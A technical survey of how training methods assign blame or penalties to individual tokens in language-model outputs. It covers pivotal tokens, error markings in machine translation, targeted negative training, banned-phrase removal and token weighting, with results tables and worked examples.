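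The search needs far fewer completions than estimating V at every prefix. For a 256-token response with one pivotal token, it estimates V at the start and at eight midpoints. At 64 completions per estimate, that takes 576 completions, compared with 16,384 for every prefix. Abdin and colleagues also reuse estimates and draw both tokens of a pair from completions they have already sampled. They keep only questions with a starting V between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard questions.

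For comparison, *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated V after every token, using 64 completions each time. This took 4,047 A100 GPU-hours for 1,610 responses, or about 2.5 GPU-hours per response. The computing time grows with the square of a response's length, because a longer response has more positions to test and more text to generate at each one.

The search can miss a token if V falls and recovers within the same part, because V is then similar at both ends. Abdin and colleagues say the search finds every pivotal token only if V moves in nearly one direction throughout. Ko and colleagues tested a simpler shortcut, estimating V only at the ends of four-token blocks, and found 41% of the drops that their token-by-token method had flagged. Some of the missed drops may have been sampling noise.

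Phi-4's first round of DPO used about 247,000 pairs from mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Its second round used about 850,000 full-length pairs, most of which GPT-4o had judged.

| Training | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| Pivotal-token round only | 53.6 | 80.5 |
| Full-length round only | 52.4 | 77.6 |
| Both rounds | 56.1 | 80.4 |

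The pivotal-token round did well on both tests, with far fewer pairs. But the two rounds also used different prompts and different ways of choosing the better response, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training on a single token.

### Pivotal tokens that look harmless

Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one of Abdin and colleagues' pairs, the model has to solve an equation with fractions. It can cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies, so the rejected token is the one that starts the other method. A reader checking the mathematics would not mark that token as an error. Under the third definition, "bad" means bad for this model, and a stronger model might succeed just as often after writing the same token.

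Improbable tokens are often harmless. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, starting its answers with each of the 20 most likely first words. One word was far more probable than the others, but the share of correct answers was almost the same after each.

Ko and colleagues identified a larger set of pivotal tokens, using seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks. They call a token a "cliff token" if the estimated V drops there by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error, a total of at least 0.18. Depending on the model, 38% to 82% of cliff tokens were the model's top choice at that position.

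Some of those top choices can't be real cliffs. Between 9% and 48% of each model's cliff tokens had a probability above 0.99, so they could lower V by at most 0.01 under the 1 − p limit, yet their measured drops were at least 0.18. The most likely explanation is sampling noise, since the method tested every position in 1,610 responses and even a few false alarms per thousand tests would produce many false cliffs. Without these tokens, roughly a third to two thirds of the cliffs are still the model's top choice.

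Noise would also help explain one of Ko and colleagues' training results. They trained three models with one-token DPO pairs and got smaller gains from these near-certain tokens than from other cliff tokens. They point out that such probabilities are hard to shift. If the drops were noise, shifting those probabilities would also have helped little.

Other cliffs are clearly real. Ko and colleagues took wrong responses and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM1K, a set of school-level problems, 60% of the continuations from just before the token succeeded, compared with 23% from just after it.

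### Five hard cases

The four definitions come apart most clearly in the following cases.

| Case | Reader's mark | No acceptable continuation | Loss of V | Cost of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word split into two tokens | Both tokens | Usually the first | Mostly the first | High for the second, which correct uses of the word need |
| Second error after the answer is lost | Both errors | An earlier token | None at the second error | Unrelated to V |
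| Error later corrected | The error | No token | A temporary loss | Can fall on a successful response |
| Omission | No obvious token | The token that closes off the missing part | The same token | Often high, because the token is ordinary |
| Misreading that surfaces later | Often the visible error | Anywhere from the misreading to the visible error | Where the misreading enters, if V was high before | Depends on the wording |

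Suppose the tokenizer splits "Sydney" into "Syd" and "ney", and a reader marks the whole word as wrong. Once the model has written "Syd", "ney" is almost certain, so "ney" can hardly lower V and gets almost no blame. Penalizing it could teach the model to misspell the city's name. But if the right and wrong words start with the same token, as "Austria" and "Australia" would if they shared "Austr", the first token is harmless and the error is in the second.

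When V is already zero, a second error can't lower it, so value-based blame gives that error no penalty, even if a reader would mark it as false. This is reasonable if the second error follows from the first, as the wrong total does in the hunting example. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied AI agents that carry out tasks over many steps. In software engineering, 40.4% of the steps after an incorrect step were also incorrect, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. But even in the last third of a run, 39% of mistakes were new rather than consequences of earlier ones. A method based on V would not penalize new mistakes made after success had become impossible.

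Value-based blame can penalize an error that the model later corrects, even when the response succeeds. Ko and colleagues describe a right answer in which V fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. It rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Neither drop was at 443, the miscalculated number that a reader would have marked. About a third of the responses with a cliff token still reached the right answer. GRPO with outcome rewards would reward every token in such a response, including the error, whereas value-based blame penalizes the drops and rewards the recovery.

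People who diagnose failed agents face the same question. *AgentRx* (2026) describes an agent that at first couldn't open some documents. An existing dataset labeled that step as the cause of the task's failure, but the agent had recovered from it and failed for another reason. For each suspected mistake, *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) therefore checks whether a later step fixed it and whether an unbroken causal path leads from it to the final failure.

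When a response is bad because it omits something, a reader has no wrong token to mark. If a medical answer stops before giving a necessary warning, every word in it may be true. The value V drops at the end-of-sequence token because the warning can no longer be added, but every good response needs that token too. *ARCHER* (2026) locates omissions by counting a missing tool call or a premature final answer as a possible first error. This works for steps, but it doesn't make any particular token wrong.

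In Lin and colleagues' sample, annotators attributed 17 of the GSM8K failures and 8 of the MATH failures to a missing step. The critical token differed from the annotators' error token in 14 of the 17 and 7 of the 8. (These are the paper's counts by position. Its table of percentages appears to swap the GSM8K figures for missing steps and misunderstandings.)

### Where an error starts and where it shows

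When the error was a misunderstanding, the critical token also differed from the marked one in 16 of 22 GSM8K cases and all 17 MATH cases. Lin and colleagues give an example in which the model writes "owed" where "paid" would have led to the right answer much more often. "Owed" is an ordinary word in a grammatical sentence, and the error may not be visible until the model calculates with the wrong relationship.

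Across all types of failure, the critical token differed from the annotated error in 65% of GSM8K cases and 87% of MATH cases. When they differed on MATH, the critical token came before the error in 56 cases and after it in 31. On GSM8K, it came before the error in 33 cases and after it in 32. We would expect the critical token to come after the error if the model could still have recovered for a while. A critical token before the error suggests the model was already committed to a wrong path when the visible error appeared.

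*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the step that introduces an error from the step that exposes it. In one case, about a 10-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes, step 2 introduces an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 discuss genes and immune cells plausibly, and the error is exposed only at step 5, which refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a diuretic drug. A checker that works forwards through the steps flags step 5. The benchmark uses deliberately corrupted reasoning, so we know where the error began, but we can't tell from this case how often models make such errors unprompted.

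Their method applies two tests to each step: whether the problem and the earlier steps support it, and whether it provides a valid basis for the next step. A checker that uses only the first test may not detect an error until a later step. Adding the second test can't delay detection, because it can only flag more steps. But the earliest flagged step may still result from an earlier error, so the method rewrites each of several candidate steps and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. On an arithmetic task with adjustable length, it scored 1 point lower than a forward-only method on the shortest problems and 10 points higher on the longest.

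Searching for an origin by rewriting steps is close to the third definition, which also depends on what would have happened after a different choice. *HPFA* (2026) defines a root cause as the earliest step whose correction can recover the final outcome, with every later step sampled afresh. The replacement must be a correction because, if any replacement counted, the first step of almost any solvable problem would qualify, since a fresh attempt might succeed regardless of what that step had been.

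The limit of 1 − p applies to misreadings too. If a model misreads a question in 95% of its attempts, V is already low before the response begins, and no token can be assigned much of the blame. Changes in V can locate a misreading that the model sometimes avoids, but finding a consistent one requires a reader, a correct solution or a stronger model.

In long tasks, the first visible sign of an error can appear long after the error itself. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and recorded when the decisive error occurred, when failure became locked in, and when the first observable evidence of failure appeared. These moments correspond loosely to the third, second and first definitions. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median first visible sign, in runs that had one, came at about step 16. A trainer who started the penalty at the visible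 sign would leave the decisive error unpenalized in a typical run.

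## Penalties confined to marked words

When a reader can mark the wrong words in a response, a trainer can use a token mask to penalize only those words. Much of the early work on this comes from machine translation. A translated sentence is often mostly right, and someone who reads only the target language can often spot its worst errors even if they couldn't write a correct translation.

### Error markings in machine translation

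In 2015, Marie and Max proposed asking users to select the correct parts of a translation. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, used such selections to train a neural translation model. The model trains normally on each selected word, and every other word has a weight of zero, so a wrong word is neither reinforced nor penalized. The wrong word stays in the prefix when the model trains on the words that follow it.

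They had no marks from real users, so they simulated them by comparing each machine translation with a human one and selecting the longest run of words the two shared. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation.

| Training on the model's own translations | German to English news | English to Spanish product text |
|---|---|---|
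| None | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Every word, no feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| One weight for each sentence (best version) | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Selected words only | 32.3 | 38.8 |

Selecting words clearly helped more than weighting whole sentences, at least with nearly error-free simulated marks. When half of the selected words were wrong, the benefit over training without feedback disappeared.

Rewarding correct words works only if the model sometimes writes them. In one example, the original model translated the German word "vorüber" as "over" in three of nine sentences. After training that rewarded those three translations, it translated "Die Krise ist vorüber" correctly, while the model trained without feedback wrote "The crisis is above all".

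*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) reports the first user study of error markings. Ten people, most of them translation students, worked on German machine translations of TED talks. They marked the wrong words in about 1,000 sentences and corrected about 1,000 others. Correcting a sentence took roughly five times as long as marking one.

Kreutzer and colleagues penalized the marked words by lowering their likelihood with a strength of 0.5, and raised the likelihood of every other word with the same strength. The model was first trained on general translation data and needed to adapt to the talks.

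| Training signal | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9 |
| Random marks | 24.1 |
| Marked words ignored, other words rewarded | 24.4 |
| Marked words penalized, other words rewarded | 24.6 |
| One weight for each sentence, computed from the marks | 24.5 |
| Corrections | 24.6 |

By this measure, marking errors therefore helped as much as correcting them, and it took far less work. The case for penalizing particular words is weaker, because penalizing the marked words added 0.2 points over ignoring them, and spreading the same information evenly over the sentence lowered the score by only 0.1. (The paper's formula for the sentence weight would give larger rewards to sentences with more errors, which may be a misprint.) Random marks did poorly partly because they covered half of all words, more than the annotators had marked, and so added more penalties.

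The annotators also disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.20 for markings and 0.54 for corrections. This measure compares only how much of each sentence they marked, so two people who marked different words, but the same number of them, would count as agreeing. The annotators could not mark missing words, and several asked for a way to do so.

### Targeted Negative Training

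A mask shows where to apply the penalty but leaves open where the lost probability should go. Zhang and colleagues, who criticized negative likelihood and unlikelihood on this point, proposed a method that sets a target for the whole distribution at every position. Targeted Negative Training works as follows:

1. Generate responses with the original model and mark the bad tokens.
2. At a marked position, take the original model's probabilities, set the marked token's probability to zero, and divide the others by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
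3. At an unmarked position, use the original model's probabilities unchanged.
4. Train the new model towards these targets.

If the original model gave the marked token probability p₀, every other token's target is its original probability divided by 1 − p₀. Among all distributions that exclude the marked token, this one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Sampling from it is equivalent to sampling from the original model and redrawing whenever the marked token comes up.

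Suppose the model can continue "The capital of Australia is" with only four tokens, and a reader has marked "Sydney". The push below is the change that one training step makes to each logit, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Token | Original probability | Target | First push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0.40 | 0.571 | +0.171 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0 | −0.300 |
| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.286 | +0.086 |
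| Perth | 0.10 | 0.143 | +0.043 |

The push on each logit is the target minus the current probability. The unmarked tokens keep their proportions, so "Melbourne" is still twice as likely as "Canberra". If a reader later marks "Melbourne" too, "Canberra" gets a target of 0.667 and "Perth" gets 0.333. Marking the same two cities in the opposite order gives the same targets.

Unlikelihood would make exactly the same first push. For a token with original probability pⱼ, the target minus the current probability is

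pⱼ / (1 − p₀) − pⱼ = p₀ pⱼ / (1 − p₀)

and unlikelihood raises that token's logit by the same amount. The two methods separate only after the model has moved. Suppose updates from other text have changed the four probabilities to those in the second column below.

| Token | Current probability | Targeted push | Unlikelihood push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0.75 | −0.179 | +0.039 |
| Sydney | 0.05 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
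| Canberra | 0.10 | +0.186 | +0.005 |
| Perth | 0.10 | +0.043 | +0.005 |

Targeted Negative Training brings the probability of "Melbourne" back down and restores that of "Canberra", because its target still depends on the original model. Unlikelihood training uses the current probabilities, so it raises the probability of "Melbourne" further.

The pushes in both tables come from the forward KL divergence, Σ q log(q/p), where q is the target and p the model's current probability. Zhang and colleagues also tried the reverse, Σ p log(p/q), after adding one millionth to every target so that none was zero. The reverse divergence penalizes a marked token's remaining probability much more heavily. In the example, it starts at about 3.5, while the forward divergence starts at 0.36.

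### What held the other words in place

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on T5 base, which has 220 million parameters. In one task the model summarized news articles, and a program marked any name or other entity that appeared in a summary but not in the article. About 21% of the original model's summaries contained such a hallucination. In the other task the model replied to online comments, and a classifier marked toxic words, which it found in about 8% of the replies.

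The baselines used negative likelihood or unlikelihood on marked tokens and ordinary likelihood training on the rest. The next table compares methods that cut hallucinations by at least 75%. Similarity is BLEU against the original model's summaries. The last two columns count obvious defects, such as a word repeated several times in a row or question marks in the middle of a sentence.

| Method | Summaries with hallucinations | Similarity | Word repeats | Stray question marks |
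|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Negative likelihood + likelihood | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood + likelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Targeted (reverse KL) + likelihood | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |

Negative likelihood produced 17 times as many word repeats as the original model. Part of the increase may come from its learning rate, which was ten times that of the other two methods. Zhang and colleagues chose each rate by the loss on held-out data, which may favour rates that are too high for negative likelihood because its loss can fall without limit. But repeats also rose from 16 to 287 in the toxicity task, where negative likelihood had the same learning rate as unlikelihood, which produced only 23.

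On summaries, the targeted method was no closer to the original model than unlikelihood was, although it caused fewer defects. The table includes only one of its five variants, which uses likelihood training at unmarked positions instead of the original model's distribution. In the toxicity task the difference was much larger:

| Method | Toxic replies | Similarity | Stray question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
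| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 4 |
| Unlikelihood + likelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 1,122 |
| Targeted (forward KL) + likelihood | 1.8% | 33.8 | 1 |
| Targeted (reverse KL), original distribution elsewhere | 1.0% | 60.2 | 3 |

The second and third rows make an unusually clean comparison because both methods used the same learning rate, put the same weight on marked tokens, and trained unmarked tokens on likelihood. Their first updates to a marked token are also identical. The fixed target prevented the stray question marks but didn't keep the replies any closer to the originals.

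Similarity rose only when the method also kept the original distribution at unmarked positions. If the model wrote "is" with probability 0.97 at such a position, likelihood training pushes that probability towards 1, while Targeted Negative Training leaves it at 0.97. This difference would explain why neither baseline exceeded a similarity of 54 on summaries or 40 on replies, however small the weight on the penalty.

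Likelihood training at least kept the model fluent. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from the baselines and left only the penalties on marked tokens, all the model's output was disfluent after a few steps. Exempting harmless tokens from the penalty didn't protect them, because the penalties still changed their probabilities through shared parameters and no likelihood term remained to counteract this.

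Zhang and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a 1-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2. For reductions in hallucination of up to 50%, their targeted methods stayed closer to the original model than the baselines did. Beyond that point, it was hard to remove more hallucinations with the targeted methods. The baselines removed more and scored better on similarity, but introduced many more obvious defects.

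A simpler alternative is to discard every bad summary. Zhang and colleagues tried this by training T5 further on only the articles whose reference summaries contained no marked entity. The hallucination rate fell only to 13.6%, and similarity to the original model fell to 48.0. Discarding a summary also removes its good words from the training data, along with any topics or phrasing that often appear alongside errors.

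One drawback of the targeted method is that the trainer must keep the original model in memory and run it at every step. Another is that the marks need to start in the right place. Ideally, the marked token is the one that makes the text unacceptable, but Zhang and colleagues marked every token of a bad phrase. They note that this is reasonable only if good replacements don't begin with the same tokens.

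### One penalty for a whole span

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, address this problem of marks that cover too much. (Lily Zhang is the first author of both papers.) Their method, Training with Annotations, applies one penalty to each marked span, meaning an unbroken run of marked tokens. If P is the probability of the whole span given its prefix, the loss is

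−|w| log(1 − P)

where w depends on the severity of the error. Its size is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors.

One example is a translation that ends in "a blessing in disguise" where the source means "a blessing in adversity". The tokenizer splits the wrong word into "dis" and "guise". As with "Syd" and "ney", the error is in the first token, and the second only completes the word.

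The paper gives no probabilities for the two tokens, so suppose they are 0.40 and 0.95. Then P = 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. For a weight of 1, the push on the logit of a token with probability p is

P / (1 − P) × (1 − p)

The first factor, 0.61, is the same for both tokens.

| Token | p | Push, span penalty | Push, unlikelihood on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| dis | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| guise | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

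An unlikelihood penalty on each token pushes "guise" down more than twice as hard as "dis". The span penalty instead pushes "dis" down about twelve times as hard as "guise", and both pushes weaken as the probability of "dis" falls. When that probability has fallen to 0.10, the span penalty's push is about 0.09 on "dis" and 0.005 on "guise".

Zhang and colleagues describe this as letting the model learn which tokens in a span to penalize. This means only that each token's share of the push within a span is proportional to 1 − p, as under negative likelihood. The rule works for "disguise" because the token at fault is the less probable one. It would fail for "Austria" and "Australia" if the shared token "Austr" had a probability of 0.40 and the model then almost always finished with the wrong ending, because most of the push would fall on "Austr".

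A long span gets a very small penalty. Ten tokens with probability 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.11, and the push on each token is only 0.02, compared with 0.8 when unlikelihood is applied to each token separately. This is reasonable if the goal is to stop the model from writing that exact span, since the model already rarely writes it. A small penalty would do less to discourage other wordings of the same error.

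### Results from human error annotations

Training with Annotations uses marks from the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), which every year has professional translators mark and grade the errors in competing systems' output. Zhang and colleagues took about 28,000 English-to-German and 31,000 Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 and 2021 competitions. On average, 11.0% of the German tokens and 13.6% of the English tokens were inside a marked error. The researchers used these data to train translation models with 602 million parameters, which were weaker on average than the systems that had produced the translations.

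They compared the method with four baselines:

- ordinary training on all the translations
- ordinary training on only the error-free ones
- DPO on pairs of translations ranked by their total error score
- a sequence-level version of their own method, which applies a single unlikelihood penalty to any translation with an error and ordinary training to the others

All the methods compared below could also use one human reference translation per source text. The scores come from MetricX, an automatic measure of translation errors, where lower is better.

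| Method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.203 | 4.938 |
| DPO | 3.564 | 4.063 |
| All translations | 3.159 | 4.094 |
| Sequence-level version | 3.158 | 3.993 |
| Error-free translations only | 2.950 | 4.004 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.882 | 3.965 |

For German, Training with Annotations did significantly better than every baseline on two automatic measures, MetricX and COMET. For Chinese to English, it was in the best group on both measures, but the sequence-level version came close.

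The sequence-level version may barely penalize anything, which would make it a poor uniform-penalty baseline for the token mask. Its name suggests that it applies the unlikelihood loss to the probability of the whole translation, which is tiny. A 40-token translation with a probability of 0.8 per token has a joint probability of about 0.00013, and the penalty would shrink by the same factor. The comparison with DPO better tests the effect of penalizing every token in the worse response, although DPO has other weaknesses. It gave the worst COMET score of all the trained models in both language pairs.

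An ablation that adds the parts of the method one at a time shows more clearly where the gains came from. These runs used the competition translations without the human references.

| Training | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.203 | 4.938 |
| All tokens | 3.573 | 4.253 |
| Tokens outside errors only | 3.488 | 4.120 |
| Span penalty on errors added | 3.325 | 4.088 |
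| Text after the first error dropped | 2.944 | 4.091 |

Half of the German improvement and four fifths of the Chinese came from ordinary training on better translations. The penalty added 0.16 points for German, which was statistically significant, and 0.03 for Chinese, which was not. These small gains depended on the choice of loss. When Zhang and colleagues replaced unlikelihood with negative likelihood on the same spans, the final score worsened from 2.944 to 3.477 for German and from 4.091 to 4.730 for Chinese. For Chinese, this was worse than the score from training on every token, including the errors.

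### The text after an error

Dropping the text after the first error improved the German score by 0.38 points, more than twice as much as the penalty did. For translation from Chinese, it did not improve the MetricX score and slightly lowered the COMET score. Zhang and colleagues don't know why the two language pairs differ. One difference is that the German test used whole paragraphs.

Some methods drop the text after an error because the trained model should rarely write that error. Training on this text at best teaches the model about situations it won't meet, and at worst adds noise. Targeted Negative Training, however, includes the positions after an error because they helped keep the model close to the original in early tests.

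The two choices are compatible because the methods have different effects at the positions after a mistake. Training with Annotations would raise the probability of each later token, and so reward another system's continuation of the mistake. Targeted Negative Training trains the model only to keep its original probabilities at those positions, so it doesn't reward the later tokens, and including them helps keep the model close to its original behavior.

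The simulated markings from 2018 suggest that good text after an error is sometimes worth rewarding too. Petrushkov and colleagues replaced all the unselected words with random ones and found only a small drop in translation quality. They suggest that a phrase can often be translated independently of its surroundings. Such independence is much less likely in a mathematical solution, where a later line may be correct only if one accepts an earlier mistake.

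### The first token of a banned phrase

With a list of unwanted phrases, no reader has to mark anything. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compile such lists by comparing a model's fiction with human writing. For example, the name "Elara" appears about 85,000 times as often in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text.

Paech and colleagues wait until the model has written a complete banned phrase, then go back to the position where the phrase began. They record the phrase's first token as rejected and a set of plausible alternatives at that position as chosen. For "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen ones "Nadia" and "Freya". They wait for the complete phrase because banning its first token everywhere would block too many other words. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on "cat" would block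 every word that starts with that token.

The rest of the phrase receives no penalty, so "atonic" is protected, as "guise" should be. The penalized first token can still be harmless. If the model writes "voice barely above a whisper", training lowers the probability of "voice" at that position, although many good sentences could have continued from it. This false positive occurs only at prefixes where the model went on to write the phrase, but shared parameters can spread the effect to other prefixes.

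Final Token Preference Optimization, the training method, works on logits and has a loss with three parts. The first makes each chosen token beat the rejected one. Let Δ be a chosen token's logit minus the rejected token's logit, and m the margin to reach, which is 2 by default. The loss for that chosen token is

log(1 + exp(m − Δ))

and its weight in the average over chosen tokens is (m − Δ)/m, limited to between 0 and 1. If "Nadia" leads "Elara" by 1 and "Freya" trails it by 1, their losses are 1.31 and 3.05 and their weights 0.5 and 1, so training concentrates on "Freya". A token that leads by 2 or more has a weight of zero. Once all the chosen tokens have reached that margin, this part of the loss switches off.

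The second part keeps the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens near their original values, with a penalty on the square of any movement beyond a free allowance. The third does the same for the rest of the vocabulary, with no allowance. The full loss is

L = L_preference + λ₁ L_target + λ₂ L_other

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two restraints. Like Targeted Negative Training, the method thus controls the entire distribution at the penalized position. But it states explicitly which tokens should replace the rejected one, instead of scaling up all the others in proportion.

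Paech and colleagues compared this loss with DPO on the same final-token pairs. Language models judged the writing quality.

| Gemma 3 12B | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 88.8% |
| New loss, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 | 87.6% |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 | 84.7% |
| New loss, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 | 88.9% |
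| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 | 86.4% |

Both methods penalized the same single tokens, so the difference must come from the losses. We can't tell from the comparison whether penalizing one token is better than penalizing the whole phrase.

DPO probably does damage because it doesn't stop in time. Its fading factor s shrinks slowly when β is small. With β = 0.1, as in the table, widening the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens by 2 logits lowers s only from 0.5 to 0.45. With β = 1, the same change lowers it to 0.12. When Paech and colleagues raised β to 1 on a list of 1,000 phrases, DPO reduced writing quality by less than 1% but removed only 74.7% of the phrases, compared with 94.4% for their own loss function.

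Their loss also needs its restraints. Raising the margin from 2 to 16, which in effect disables the stopping rule, reduced writing quality to 19.6 and made the model repeat single words. Removing the restraint on the chosen and rejected logits reduced quality to 39.7. Making that restraint eight times as strong preserved writing quality but removed only 55.9% of the banned phrases. The first two models collapsed even though each example penalized only one token, much as T5 did when nothing anchored its unmarked positions.

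The loss also worked on Mistral Small, where it removed 89.5% of the phrases on a list of 1,000 without reducing quality. Llama 3.3 70B was more fragile, so Paech and colleagues had to train only its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits, and they removed 66.4% of the phrases.

### Penalties on failed tool calls

Software can mark tokens as well. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning behind two coding agents, the larger of which has 225.8 billion parameters, far more than any model above. The agents work in steps and can call a tool at each one, for example to run a command. When a tool call leads to an error, the training adds a reward of −0.05 to only the tokens of that step.

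This small penalty accompanies a much larger signal for the whole run. A run that passes the final check, such as a project's own tests, gets a reward of 1, and one that fails gets 0. As in GRPO, every token the agent wrote in a run has the same advantage, here the run's reward minus the average of the other runs on the same task. (The average gives longer runs more weight.)

Suppose the other runs average 0.5, and the step penalty simply adds to the advantage. The tokens then receive the following signals:

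| Step | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Without a tool error | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| With a tool error | +0.45 | −0.55 |

In a successful run, training still reinforces the failed call, but slightly less than the other steps. The call would receive a negative signal only if the other runs averaged more than 0.95. In a failed run, the harmless steps receive ten elevenths of the penalty on the failed call. The signal is therefore nearly uniform across steps, unlike with the strict masks used in translation.

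A strong penalty would be risky, because a tool error is only a rough sign of a mistake. An agent may learn something useful from a command that fails, and the penalized step can contain sound reasoning followed by one mistyped file name. Poolside says the penalty is meant to discourage long chains of malformed calls, while the final check judges the whole run. The larger agent solved 74.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but that score reflects its entire training, so it doesn't show how much the step penalty contributed.

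## Token weights estimated by a model

Most bad responses have no marks showing where the errors are, and software can flag only some kinds of error. In the remaining cases, a trainer can use a model to estimate how much of the penalty each token should get. The most direct method is to sample continuations after every token, which took Ko and colleagues about 2.5 GPU-hours per response. Methods that need less compute make a few extra passes over the finished response and approximate each token's contribution to the failure by a substitute measure, such as how unlikely the token was, or how much less likely it becomes when the model is given the answer.

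### The model's own confidence

The signal that takes the least compute is the probability the model gave each token when generating it. *TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this signal to train a model on problems without known answers. Its method, Test-Time Policy Optimization, samples 64 responses to each problem and treats the most common final answer as correct. Responses with any other answer get a negative GRPO advantage.

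The most common answer is often wrong. When Qwen3-1.7B worked on AIME 2026, a set of competition problems, its most common answer was wrong for about 85% of them. On those problems, about 79% of the responses that disagreed with the most common answer were also wrong, so most of the penalties still fell on wrong answers, and about a fifth fell on right ones.

To decide which tokens of a dissenting response to penalize, the method scores each one by

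score = −log p × (1 − H)

where H is the entropy at that position, rescaled so that the lowest value in the response is 0 and the highest is 1. Entropy is low when the model is nearly sure of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. The mask keeps the half of the tokens with the highest scores. The assumption is that an unlikely token at a point where the model was otherwise sure is probably a slip.

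The probabilities and entropies in the next table are invented.

| Token | p | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "surprisingly", harmless but rare | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.74 |
| "vertical", a slip for "horizontal" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.40 |
| "So", where "Thus" would also do | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| "Sydney", a mistake the model believes | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| "of" | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The slip gets a high score, but a harmless rare word scores even higher, and the mistake that the model is confident in scores below "So". This happens because the score measures how surprising a token is, rather than how much it contributes to the error. Wang and colleagues say the mask targets "confident errors", but an error the model is confident in has a high probability and so a low score. "Sydney" may still end up in the penalized half, because most tokens in a typical response are even more predictable.

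In one of their examples, the model places a side of a square along a horizontal line and then calls it vertical. The mask keeps "which is vertical" and drops correct coordinates such as "(s, s)". (Some of the paper's text describes the mask as removing unlikely tokens at low-entropy positions, but its formula, algorithm and example all keep them.)

Without the mask, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.1, 2.1 and 4.7 points lower on three competition benchmarks. These drops are hard to explain by the pushes on individual tokens alone, because GRPO's push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If more than half of a response's tokens have probabilities above 0.99, the mask mostly removes tokens whose probabilities would barely have changed. Many small pushes may add up in the shared parameters, or some of the difference may be chance.

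Wang and colleagues have a particular reason to want a mask, because they use GRPO only on the dissenting responses. They train on the others in a different way, so no positive advantages cancel the penalty on shared wording. Their updates also cover only the first 1,024 tokens of a response, so errors after that point get no penalty.

### Two models that disagree

A second model can help to separate errors from words that are merely rare. Lin and colleagues, who defined critical tokens by sampling, also proposed cDPO, which finds them with less compute. They sample 64 solutions to each problem, then train one copy of a model on the correct solutions and another on common incorrect ones. A token is a candidate critical token if the copy trained on incorrect solutions assigns it a much higher probability than the other copy does.

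Let P⁺ be a token's probability under the copy trained on correct solutions and P⁻ its probability under the other. With the setting used in the experiments, the score is

s = (P⁺)² / P⁻, divided by the sum of the same quantity over the vocabulary

and the token's weight in the rejected response is 1 − s. The chosen response keeps a weight of 1 on every token.

In the earlier example, the model writes "owed" where "paid" would have led to the right answer. Suppose the only options are "owed", "paid" and "spent", with the following probabilities.

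| Token | P⁺ | P⁻ | s | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paid | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| owed | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| spent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

"Owed" gets almost the full penalty, and "paid" would get very little. "Spent" gets nearly as much as "owed", even though the two copies agree about it. If the copies agree on every token at a position, s equals the token's probability p and the weight is 1 − p, so the weight again measures only surprise.

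Lin and colleagues compared cDPO with other forms of preference training on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The table gives the average over the three models.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO (better of two versions) | 71.3 | 30.5 |
| RPO, which is DPO plus likelihood training on the chosen response | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

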